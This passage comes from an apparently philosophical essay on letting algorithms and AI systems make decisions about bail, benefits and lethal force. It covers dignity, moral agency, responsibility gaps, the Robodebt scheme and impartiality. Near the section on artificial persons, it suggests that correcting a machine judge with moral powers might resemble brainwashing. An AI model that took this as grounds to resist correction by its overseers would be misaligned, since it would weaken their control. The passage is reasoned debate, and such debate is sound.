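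According to Tamez and Symons, the public expects judges to interpret the law and give reasons. A judge who relied on AI to do this could become an overseer of a machine's output. She might lose skills she no longer practised, be unable to explain a recommendation she could not understand, or stay close to whatever the system suggested first. As evidence of this last effect, they cite the American federal sentencing guidelines, which judges still follow closely even though the Supreme Court has made them advisory. People wrote the guidelines in the 1980s, so the problem is older than AI. Tamez and Symons take their examples of lost skills from education rather than from courts.

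The dignity of office helps explain why a court would remove a judge for tossing a coin, even if the toss was fair to both sides, since it made the court look frivolous. But many occupations have lost standing when machines took over part of the work, and this doesn't usually wrong the customers. Tamez and Symons themselves accept that it might be good if some roles lost dignity. The detained woman has an interest in the standing of judges mainly because of its effects. If people stopped respecting courts, for example, a jailer might ignore an order to release her. Tamez and Symons conclude only that AI should assist judges without replacing their judgment, and that judges need training and systems they can understand.

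### The decision to kill

The dignity objection has been most prominent in the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. In a 2013 report to the United Nations, Christof Heyns, then its Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked readers to assume that these weapons could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average. He wrote that it might still be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, and that if so, no degree of technical competence could justify the weapons.

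Heyns argued that a human being has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. "Machines lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. Presenting the report, he said that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he argued that these weapons raise a question about the right to dignity as well as the right to life. They reduce the target, he wrote, to "an object that has to be destroyed", who cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity (quoted in Sharkey). Some governments have taken up this reasoning, according to *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Pop's post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

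Campaigners against autonomous weapons have a practical reason to emphasise dignity. A common objection is that these weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but Rosert and Sauer observe in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this suggests the weapons become acceptable once they can. The dignity objection would still apply then. But Lim (2019) points out in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting a threat to dignity assumes what the objectors need to prove. Human Rights Watch argues that the threat arises because these machines would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a human life. Since a bullet cannot understand that value either, the argument has to be about the decision to kill rather than the weapon.

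An artillery crew that shells a set of map coordinates does not decide to kill any particular person, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Heyns accepts part of this comparison with autonomous weapons, saying that the absence of deliberation was one of the reasons for banning landmines. He could defend artillery by saying that an officer has thought about the target. But an officer who releases an autonomous weapon can also think about the place, the time and the people it is likely to find there. The two officers' decisions differ in how specific they are, and the artillery officer's is not always more specific.

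Human deliberation can also make a killing more degrading. Suppose a soldier who hates the enemy mocks a prisoner before shooting him. The soldier knows he is killing a human being and has thought about it, yet most people would consider this a worse insult than death from an autonomous weapon. Heyns replies that soldiers are capable of depravity but also of grace and compassion, whereas a machine designed to meet minimum standards cannot rise above them. This is a serious point, but if soldiers sometimes spare people whom a machine would have killed, the outcomes differ, and the objection is no longer just about who decides. If a soldier would have fired anyway, a person killed by a machine has lost only the chance to make an appeal that would have failed. Even that chance may have some value to a man who can plead with his killer face to face, but the target of a distant sniper never has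 it.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher tries to make the dignity objection more precise. On his view, human dignity implies a short list of basic rights, including rights not to be severely humiliated and not to be used merely as a means. Sharkey reports his conclusion that an autonomous weapon does not demean civilians simply because a machine makes the decision. It can violate their dignity by making them live in such dread that their mental suffering resembles the effect of torture, but remotely controlled drones can do the same. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too, so opponents should not rely on dignity alone.

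If being killed by a machine's decision were always an indignity, it would be one even for a pilot attacking a ship. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) mentions defending a ship against incoming aircraft as a task in which an autonomous system could more easily stay within legal and ethical limits. It is hard to see why the pilot's dignity would suffer more from such a system than from a gunner who had three seconds to react. Heyns's objection is more plausible when there is time to deliberate and the target poses no immediate threat, as when an army hunts for particular people in a city.

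Heyns himself drew a connection with courts, noting that we let machines make mechanical observations, such as line calls in sport, but not the value judgments needed in a trial. But detention differs from killing because a human being can still listen to the woman and release her after the formula detains her, whereas nothing can make up for a lack of recognition once a person is dead. So even if it is always wrong to let machines decide to kill, it may not be wrong to let them decide on bail.

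### Contemptuous human deciders

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Huq questions the assumption that a human decider respects people more than a machine does. Welfare offices and criminal courts handle so many cases that a person may get only a few minutes with a powerful stranger, who discusses their failings in public and may dislike them. Huq suggests that an impersonal machine that does not look down on anyone might often be better for people's dignity. For example, a man who has to tell a benefits agency that he can no longer wash himself may well prefer to type it into a form.

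Huq is surely right about some cases, but his example does not refute Susienka's argument. She says that only a moral agent can give recognition, not that every moral agent does, and a contemptuous magistrate also fails to bear the moral weight. The example does show that the equal-outcome comparison must match the magistrate and the program in manners as well as accuracy. We learn little about the difference between human beings and machines by comparing an ideal magistrate with an ordinary program, or a polite program with a rude magistrate.

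The woman has different complaints about a contemptuous magistrate and an accurate formula. The magistrate insults her by regarding her as beneath him, which the formula cannot do because it has no opinion of her. But he could have done better and can still apologise, whereas the formula could never have seen her as a person. If a real court offers her only these two, she might reasonably choose the formula. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and she does not insist that we prevent them from having one. Whether human deciders are usually more respectful in practice is an empirical question, and Huq offers plausible assumptions about it rather than evidence.

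Huq also considers people who want a human decider because they hope for mercy, much as Heyns wants the target of an attack to be able to appeal to the enemy's humanity. Huq replies that mercy is at the decider's discretion, so it is a poor basis for a right. However, one could have a claim to ask for mercy without a claim to receive it. Someone who writes to a president for a pardon may think the president owes it to her to at least read the letter.

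### Is dignity a substitute for better arguments?

Some philosophers would prefer to drop the word "dignity". The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept in 2003, and in 2025 Jon Rueda and his co-authors made a similar case in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*. Green, in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?*, summarises their criticisms in order to answer them. They say that appeals to dignity provoke strong emotions, can end a discussion without giving reasons, and are made by both sides of the debate about robots that care for the elderly. They also say the word often stands in for a more precise complaint, such as one about discrimination, harm, loss of autonomy, treating people as objects, or the disappearance of human beings from some practice, and they would rather state that complaint directly. They describe dignity as a Western and Christian idea.

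Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, replies that we should define complicated words rather than banish them, and that ideas can spread far beyond the culture they come from. The claim that dignity is a Western idea is also open to doubt. In *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, Chengeta judges autonomous weapons by the African idea of *ubuntu*, or humanity, which he traces to pre-colonial Zimbabwe. Green adds that dignity's main purpose in human rights law is the practical one of preventing atrocities. These are good reasons for lawyers to keep the word, but they don't show that it adds anything to the more precise complaints.

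The detention case lets us check whether it does. The outcome is the same whether the magistrate or the formula decides, so there is no difference in harm or in the woman's freedom of movement, and we can suppose that neither discriminates. The only complaint left on the list is that no human being took part in the decision. But Fritts and Cabrera's vacuum cleaner shows that leaving people out is not wrong in itself. To explain why it might be wrong in a courtroom, we have to appeal to what people owe one another as persons, which is what defenders of dignity were trying to describe. Tamez and Symons mention another case that the precise complaints do not cover well. If a mortuary throws the bodies of unknown people into a skip, it treats them without dignity, although they can no longer suffer or choose anything.

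The critics still have a point about Susienka's argument, because its premises are about recognition respect and moral weight, and she could remove the word "dignity" from the conclusion without weakening it. Someone who says a machine decision violates dignity should therefore be able to say what respect required and who failed to show it.

### The machine, the choice and the convention

If a machine decision is an insult, the insult probably comes from the people who chose the formula, because they have attitudes to the woman and the formula has none. One court might adopt the formula after finding that its magistrates were jailing people on impulse, while another might adopt it because it thinks suspected burglars are not worth a magistrate's time. Even if both courts detain the woman correctly, the second insults her. Nolan describes a subtler version of this, in which everyone who works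 on a computerised bureaucracy cares about efficiency and nobody feels responsible for the people it affects. Claimants may then feel, with some justice, that they do not matter to the people who work there, even if none of those people despise them.

The first court is the harder case, because it used the formula out of concern for defendants. If it still insults the woman, that may be because of a convention. The philosopher Robert Sparrow takes a similar view of robotic weapons. He argues that the strongest version of the dignity objection treats the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a means by which soldiers kill, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention. In *Robots and respect*, he concludes that the case against these weapons has weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, but is still strong enough to require a ban.

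Conventions about respect can change. Huq suggests that what strikes us as dehumanising may seem merely sensible to our children. This has already happened with some machines. Hardly anyone now feels slighted when their bank gives them cash from a machine. But an insult that depends on convention is still a real insult. Spitting at someone's feet is insulting only because people understand it that way, and a person who knows this and does it anyway has no excuse.

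Some forms of degradation do not depend on convention. Slavery degraded enslaved people even though many societies accepted it for centuries. One could argue that machine detention would also remain wrong after everyone had got used to it, because nobody would have thought about what the cell meant to this woman. But slavery did its victims terrible harm whether or not people accepted it, while machine detention does no extra harm in the equal-outcome comparison. The convention therefore seems to explain the insult well in minor matters such as parking fines. It is less convincing for prison, where many people would want someone to have thought about the prisoner even if no one else expected it.

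While the convention lasts, a court that adopts the formula could try to express respect in another way, such as by sending an official to tell the woman the result in person and listen to her. Susienka would object that the official is only reporting a decision that nobody has made their own. Her objection would be much weaker if the official could also release the woman.

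## Moral agency and responsibility

One objection to machine decisions that does not depend on dignity is that a scoring formula, unlike a magistrate, does not understand moral reasons. Perhaps, then, it should not decide who goes to jail. Another common worry is that the person harmed by a bad decision may have nobody to blame. These worries are related, because most philosophers think that the ability to act on moral reasons is part of what makes it fair to blame someone. But a court could address the second worry by making an official answer for everything the formula does, and the formula would still not understand moral reasons.

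### Standards of moral agency

The least demanding standard concerns only behaviour. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, call something an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change without outside stimulus, and can alter the rules by which it changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. An agent is good if all its actions respect a chosen threshold for acceptable behaviour, and evil if any action violates it. A magistrate who wrongly detains one person in thirty years could therefore be evil, depending on the threshold. This "mind-less morality" requires no free will, mental states or responsibility, so animals and organisations can be moral agents too.

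Some existing machines meet this standard, depending on how one describes them. Suppose the court's formula recalculates its points every night from the latest records of missed court dates. A lawyer who sees only the scores will notice that its rules change, but an engineer who can see the recalculation procedure may say that it follows the same rule every night. Floridi and Sanders accept this result because they think agency always depends on a *level of abstraction*, the set of features one chooses to observe.

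Their standard is practical because an agency can discover that its program is harming people, and switch it off, without a theory of consciousness. But the standard separates being a moral agent from being responsible, which many philosophers regard as a mistake. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise and blame. The dispute is partly about what "moral agent" means, but it matters to the arrested woman because a machine could pass the behavioural test without understanding anything about her. Anyone who thinks the court owes her a moral agent must therefore mean something more than a machine that passes the test.

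*Black Box Deployed* (2025) defends judging language models by whether their observable behaviour reliably approximates human moral action, without requiring understanding or consciousness. It also reports that ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024, already handled its test scenarios impressively. Others doubt how much such results mean. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem", in which we can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training texts. Models can also answer from several incompatible moral points of view instead of a stable one. This inconsistency should worry even someone who cares only about behaviour, because a model that adopts a different morality when a lawyer rephrases her request is not reliable.

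A more demanding standard is *responsiveness to reasons*, which requires a moral agent to recognise reasons for or against an act and to act for those reasons. The scoring formula adds points for a missed court date, but it cannot consider whether the woman missed it because her son was in hospital, unless someone has already added an input for that. Véliz gives the example of programs that find customers for expensive and nearly worthless colleges by targeting people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. These programs cannot wonder whether it is right to prey on such people, or look for more ethical work. She says that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it.

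This was a fair description of most software in 2021. A language model, however, may well change its draft order when a lawyer tells it about the hospital, or decline to write a misleading letter to a benefits claimant and explain why. Véliz could reply that training made the model do this, so it is still following instructions indirectly when it refuses. But parents and teachers also trained the magistrate. If her reasons are her own and the model's are not, the difference must be in what the training produced.

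Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, claims that language models lack *commitment*. A model calculates how probable each possible next word is and then usually picks one partly at random, so the same case file might produce an order for detention on Monday and for release on Tuesday. Keshet denies that this variation amounts to choice, and he must be right, since a coin toss varies too. He is less convincing when he argues that reasons do not guide a model, on the grounds that probabilities learned from data fully describe how it works. A complete physical description of a magistrate's brain would not show that she had no reasons. His remark that a model does not own its outputs as commitments seems more important. A magistrate who releases one defendant and detains another in the same position has to explain the difference or admit a mistake, whereas a model with no record of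 the first case has no earlier commitment to uphold.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, reach a similar conclusion about present systems from a different starting point. They follow the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a person, for political purposes, is someone with two *moral powers*: a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that neither power requires feelings. They do not believe that current language models have these powers, even with added software that lets models plan and remember, partly because the powers belong to someone who persists and exercises them over a whole life. They also do not expect the powers to appear spontaneously in future models, though they think engineers may soon be able to build them on purpose.

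Véliz thinks that this could not succeed without *sentience*, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Philosophers of mind call an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences a "zombie". Véliz imagines a moral zombie, which gives to charity, breaks promises and apologises just as we do, but feels nothing. If it is standing on your foot and you tell it that this hurts, it steps off. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, because it has never felt pain and so has no idea why pain matters. She argues that acting for moral reasons requires valuing things, that a being without feelings cannot value anything, and that an algorithm's so-called values are only items on a list with numbers attached.

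Véliz does not require a decider to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what pain is like. So her standard would let the resident alien judge the burglary case if the alien can suffer at all. Véliz also points to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but feel no guilt or sympathy and, she thinks, cannot appreciate morality. They are good evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so sentience isn't enough either, and the example suggests that concern for others is the crucial thing. Véliz disagrees with Howells-Whitaker and Lazar about whether there could be concern without any feeling.

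Véliz also worries that if we call algorithms moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about what we say in public, but it doesn't affect whether an algorithm could be a moral agent.

### Acting for the right reasons

Suppose, then, that the formula and the language model are not moral agents in any sense that requires understanding. It does not follow that they should not decide cases, since a thermometer is not a moral agent and nobody minds. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, try to supply the missing step. They are writing about autonomous weapons, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

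1. Anyone who makes certain grave decisions, such as whether to kill someone, should make them for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must take something to count in favour of the act, and this requires attitudes such as beliefs or desires.
3. Machines have no such attitudes, so they act for no reasons at all.
4. So a machine cannot make these decisions as one should make them, even if it chooses exactly what a good person would have chosen.

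The objection does not depend on how well the machine performs. Purves and colleagues consider it pro tanto, meaning that it always counts against using the machine but other considerations can outweigh it. If autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, it might still be right to use them.

The first premise is easiest to test on someone who does the right thing from a bad motive. Purves and colleagues discuss a racist soldier who joins the army because he wants to kill people of another race, but shoots only enemy fighters whom the laws of war allow him to shoot. A courtroom version would be a magistrate who detains the arrested woman because she once rejected his brother, although her file justifies detention. One could say that his order is right even though he is a bad magistrate, just as a shopkeeper who gives correct change only to protect his reputation still gives the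 customer all she is owed. On this view, motives matter when we judge people but not their actions.

But if the magistrate's motive came to light, most lawyers would expect another court to rehear the case, even if that court was sure to order detention. They might want this because nobody can trust the first order. Yet even if three independent judges had checked the file and all would detain her, it would be odd to tell the woman that she has no complaint about being locked up out of spite. So the premise is plausible for detention and perhaps for dismissal from a job, but much less plausible for parking fines.

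However, the woman resents the magistrate's spiteful reason, whereas a formula has no reasons at all. To support their argument, Purves and colleagues need an example of someone who lacks good reasons without having bad ones. They offer a sociopathic soldier who follows his orders correctly but is indifferent to the lives he takes. They think we would be uneasy about sending such a man to war, and more uneasy about an official policy of recruiting thousands like him. Many people would share this reaction. But some of the unease is surely about what he might do later, and it's difficult to set that worry aside merely because we are asked to.

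Real soldiers are not ideal moral agents. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that it is better to use a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On this view, only ideal soldiers would be preferable because of their reasons, and even then the weapon might be the better choice if it saved lives. The strength of this argument depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. If killing from hatred is much worse, and quite common, the weapon is better. If both are equally bad, soldiers who usually act for good reasons are better. A court choosing between a formula and its magistrates faces a similar comparison, although it can remove a magistrate whose spite becomes known.

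Perhaps the people who introduce a machine supply the reasons it lacks. When a man leaves instructions in his will, his reasons explain who gets the house, even though he is dead and a solicitor's clerk does the paperwork. Similarly, the officials who wrote the scoring formula added points for missed court dates because they wanted defendants to come to trial and thought that people who had missed one date were likely to miss another. If these points lead to the woman's detention, the officials' reasons explain why she is detained.

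This reply works well for simple formulas, but less well for systems that learn. If a language model treats something in the woman's file as a sign of danger, and nobody chose that or knows about it, then no human reason explains why she is in jail and her neighbour is not. The officials had a reason to use the model, but that reason applies equally to every defendant. On this point the crude formula does better than the language model, even though the model seems much closer to being a moral agent.

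### Is ethics personal?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has a different account of what a machine lacks. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that ethical decisions belong to particular people in a way that scientific ones do not. In his main example, Adam must decide whether doctors should keep treating his father, Zack, who is in a coma. If they stop, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam asks an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps well.

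Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish but Brian is sensible to use an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage. If the app is wrong, Brian can say he relied on the best advice available, but Adam can't use that excuse because any remorse he comes to feel will be about his own decision. Sparrow adds that how seriously we take moral advice depends partly on who gives it. We listen to someone who has faced the same choice and speaks seriously about it, but might learn little from the same sentence printed on a tea towel. Sparrow argues that a machine cannot have this *moral authority* because it has not lived a life that could show it understands what is at stake.

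The example is persuasive partly because Zack is Adam's father, whereas the arrested woman is a stranger to the magistrate. If the magistrate falls ill and a colleague takes over the case, we would be troubled if the colleague reached a different result because of her own life history. Sparrow can reply that the colleague would still have to make the decision her own, and could feel remorse if it turned out badly. This seems right, and it is compatible with equal treatment, since two magistrates can each take a decision personally and both order release. But Adam also uses the app only for advice. The example shows that he remains responsible for what he does with that advice, which is a reason for magistrates not to use a score to avoid responsibility, but it is less relevant to a formula that decides alone.

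Sparrow goes further and suggests that only creatures with faces and bodies as expressive as ours could convince us that they felt remorse. This is too strict. Appeal courts often give their decisions in writing, and after forty years the resident alien's neighbours would presumably have learned to read her emotions, even if she had no face. Sparrow allows that a machine might become a moral reality to us by living alongside us, though he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine.

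### A moral agent with claims of its own

None of these objections would apply to a machine that was a full moral agent, able to act for the right reasons and to feel, or at least recognise, the gravity of sending someone to jail. But such a machine might have claims on us. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that anything with both moral powers would be a person, entitled to make claims in its own right, whether or not it could suffer. If Véliz is right that moral agency requires sentience, the machine could also suffer, and a court that made it hear bail cases day and night without rest or pay would be mistreating it.

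People who want machine judges face a dilemma. If the machine is not a moral agent, the objections to judges without moral agency apply. If it is one, it has moral claims that limit how we may use it. Such claims don't stop humans from serving as magistrates, and a machine magistrate could also have working hours, time off and the right to resign. But courts want machines because they are cheap and easy to copy, correct and switch off. Correction raises the most difficult problem. Adjusting a formula that makes mistakes wrongs nobody, but adjusting a person's sense of justice until it gives the results a ministry prefers is closer to brainwashing, and it would also be bad for defendants.

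One response is that artificial persons would have different claims from ours. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour this view, because a system that can run in many copies, or stop and restart, needs different things to survive and has different motives for cooperating. Such a system might not mind working all night, but if engineers designed it not to mind, its consent might not count for much. Another response is to reject Rawls's account of persons and deny that an unfeeling machine has any claims. Anyone who takes this view must explain why the powers that qualify the machine to judge us do not also give it moral standing.

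### Responsibility gaps

A decision can also go wrong. If a magistrate carelessly detains the wrong woman, someone is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this may not be so with machines that learn, and called the result a *responsibility gap*: a harm or wrong for which someone should answer although no one can fairly be held responsible. People normally answer for a machine because they control it. But what a learning machine does depends partly on what it has encountered since it left the factory. One can state the problem as four claims:

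- If a machine's decision seriously wrongs someone, then somebody is responsible for the wrong.
- People are responsible only for what they could control or foresee.
- Nobody could control or foresee some of the decisions that learning machines make.
- A machine cannot be responsible for anything itself.

Each claim is plausible, but they cannot all be true when an unforeseeable decision wrongs someone. Sparrow made the problem famous in 2007 with the example of an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could do unexpected things. The officer who launched it did not order this attack and could not have predicted it, and nobody can punish the weapon. Sparrow believed it is wrong to fight a war unless someone can answer for the deaths, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

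In the detention case, even if the magistrate and the formula each wrongly detain ten people out of a hundred, those ten might have someone to blame only if the magistrate decided. But a careful magistrate is not to blame when the evidence misleads her, and many legal systems do not let people sue judges even for careless errors. Human courts therefore have responsibility gaps too, and the formula adds one only where the magistrate would have been at fault.

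Some philosophers deny that learning machines create gaps in responsibility. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame for wrongful killing by autonomous weapons. One defence of this view is that people can be to blame for harm they could not predict in detail. The owner of an aggressive dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but he can foresee that it may bite someone and is to blame if he lets it loose. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) discusses whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. A designer who released the program knowing it could rewrite itself would have a weak case for denying responsibility. Sparrow now seems closer to this view. In his 2021 paper, he writes that if a machine faces ethical questions that its designers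 or users could not anticipate, one or both of them become responsible for whatever it does. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument, unless people can be responsible for something without being to blame for it.

The dog comparison does not close every gap in responsibility. If a court tests a formula thoroughly for three years and the formula still makes an error that nobody foresaw, the officials took a reasonable risk, as parents do when they let a child walk to school. Blaming the officials as if they had been reckless would be unfair.

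Someone could agree to answer for a machine's error even if they did nothing wrong. Employers already pay for accidents their employees cause, even when the employer is not at fault. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, think public agencies should arrange this from the beginning. They call it an *ethics sink* when responsibility disappears between officials and software, and argue that this always results from design decisions. An agency can keep records, name the official who answers for each kind of decision, and make sure staff can check whether the software is working. An agency that does not do these things is negligent.

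It makes sense for someone to accept responsibility in advance for a non-human system's decisions. If the system makes an error, she can explain it, apologise, pay compensation and resign, though accepting responsibility does not make her guilty of the error. If the victim wants an explanation and compensation, there is no responsibility gap. There may be one if he wants a guilty person to suffer for what happened, but it is not obvious that he is entitled to that.

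Others have suggested holding the machine itself responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots that must tell friends from enemies should also be able to interpret and respond to blame, because they will certainly make mistakes. A robot that improves when people blame it would be useful. But Véliz calls punishing a robot mere staging, since locking it in a cell deprives it of nothing it values. Schmitz and Bryson make the related point that a ministry can discipline officials because they care about their jobs, families and limited time. Unless machines come to care about something, blaming them is only a way of adjusting their behavior.

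One can also accept that nobody is responsible but deny that this is a serious objection. Simpson and Müller (2016) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that whether autonomous weapons distribute risk fairly is a more important moral question than who is responsible for what they do. John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, went further in 2022 and argued that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. He had in mind *tragic choices*, in which every option violates some serious obligation. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will wrong somebody whatever she does and may carry this for the rest of her life, a burden nobody would have to bear if a machine chose.

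Danaher's argument applies to few of the decisions that courts and agencies make. Stopping the benefits of a man who qualifies for them is not a tragic choice. Even in the ventilator case, the doctor's distress may express something that the dead patient's family value, though she suffers greatly. Managers who want to avoid blame also have an interest in calling their choices tragic. Danaher recognizes that responsibility has benefits too, and he recommends delegating to machines only in some cases.

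### Moral crumple zones

Sometimes the wrong person is blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zones*, which Yeung used in her warning, for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

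In March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez is an imperfect example of a crumple zone, since investigators found that her phone had distracted her. But her job was to watch a machine for hours in case it made a rare mistake, which humans are bad at, and the people who designed the job were not charged.

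A magistrate with three minutes for each file could end up in a similar position. If she signs the formula's orders and someone released under one of them kills somebody, the newspapers will criticize her by name. She might deserve some of the criticism, especially if she could have refused to work in this way. But if the court keeps her in that role mainly so that someone can take the blame, it wrongs her and does nothing for defendants.

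### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a useful test of these ideas because a Royal Commission later investigated who had done what. The scheme checked whether people on benefits had earned more than they had declared. The law required the agency to assess their income for each fortnight, but the program took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other half. The program would treat her as having earned A$500 every fortnight, including those in which she had declared no income. Unless she could produce old payslips to prove otherwise, it would calculate a debt.

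The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In July 2023, the Royal Commission reported that the scheme had saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, although the government had expected to save billions. Catherine Holmes, the commissioner, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts.

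The table sets out who could answer for each step, using what the Commission found.

| Step | Who took it | What they could answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing the averaging method | Senior officials in the benefits department | The method itself. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it did not fit the legislation |
| Taking it to Cabinet | Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services | Failing to ask why earlier advice about new legislation had disappeared. The Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies |
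| Writing the software | Programmers | Errors in the code, but the arithmetic did what the department had asked for |
| Calculating a debt | The program | Nothing |
| Dealing with the people who complained | Junior staff | How they treated callers, but not a method that they could not change |
| Continuing after warnings | Senior officials and later ministers | Carrying on, or failing to make proper inquiries, after tribunal members had ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt |

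There was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because the program did not learn, and anybody who understood it could predict what it would do to a student with irregular earnings. The junior staff were closer to moral crumple zones, because they took the calls from angry and frightened people while their superiors defended the scheme. One of them, Colleen Taylor, had no power to fix the scheme but wrote to the head of the department in 2017 to explain what was wrong with it, and the people who could have fixed it did not act.

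It was still hard to hold anyone responsible. The programmers could point to the officials who had written the specification, the officials to their ministers, and the ministers to what the officials had told them. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached its code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had left. This supports Schmitz and Bryson, because excuses would have been harder to make if the agency had named one official to answer for the legality of every automated debt. It also suggests that an ethics sink does not need software. Schmitz and Bryson describe how civil servants give up some freedom to act on their convictions and in exchange carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules.

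We can alter the case to produce a real gap. Imagine that the lawyers had approved the scheme, that officials had tested it honestly, and that a learning program then billed the student A$3,000 because of a pattern in her records that nobody could have anticipated. No one would be to blame, and no official would have reason to be ashamed. She would still not owe the money, and the government could still return it, explain what had happened, apologise and compensate her. The actual government repaid the debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

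## Impartiality and its appearance

The arrested woman in the detention case might prefer the scoring formula to the magistrate because the formula has no grudge against her and no ties to the police or her family. Supporters of machine deciders often regard impartiality as their best argument, but impartiality has several parts, and a machine can have some without the others. Courts also require deciders to look impartial, which causes a problem if machines look more impartial than they are.

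### Four senses of impartiality

A decider has *no stake* in a case if it neither gains nor loses from the result. A magistrate whose brother owns the burgled shop has a stake. A decider has *no prejudice* if it does not hold irrelevant features against people or make up its mind before considering the evidence. It is *consistent* if it treats like cases alike. It gives claims their *due weight* if each consideration affects the result as much as it should.

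Human decision-makers are often impartial in some ways and not others. The economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. The judges gained nothing from this and presumably had nothing against those children, but their sentencing was inconsistent. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites this work together with a well-known 2011 study, in which parole rulings became less favourable as a session went on and recovered after the judges had eaten. Critics replied that the parole cases did not come up in random order, so hunger may not explain the pattern.

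A coin has no stake in the outcome and no prejudice, but it is inconsistent and gives no weight to anything. The formula also has no stake, and it treats the factors it counts with perfect consistency. But it cannot account for why someone missed a court date, so it treats a mother whose son was in hospital the same as a man who had fled the country. A decision-maker that cannot give a consideration its due weight is therefore consistent only in a limited sense.

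It seems reasonable to call a formula prejudiced in its effects, even though it cannot despise anybody, if its designers added points for living in a district that had nothing to do with the risk. A defendant from there would be no better off than before a magistrate who disliked the place. The same goes for a language model, which could acquire a similar tendency from its training texts without anyone intending it.

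The formula clearly has no stake in the outcome and is consistent, but it may be biased and may give claims the wrong weight. A language model can at least take the hospital into account, but it is less consistent because it may not give the same order twice.

### Justice must be seen to be done

In 1923 magistrates in Sussex convicted a motorcyclist called McCarthy of dangerous driving after a collision. Their acting clerk, whose job was to advise them on the law, belonged to a firm of solicitors representing the other party in a claim against McCarthy. He withdrew with the magistrates to consider the verdict, but they said they had not consulted him. The High Court believed them and quashed the conviction anyway. In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924) Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, said that justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

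The court objected to the circumstances in which the magistrates decided, and its objection would have applied even if any other court would have convicted McCarthy. It did not find that he was innocent or that the magistrates had reasoned badly. The rule is one of the closest in law to the equal-outcome comparison.

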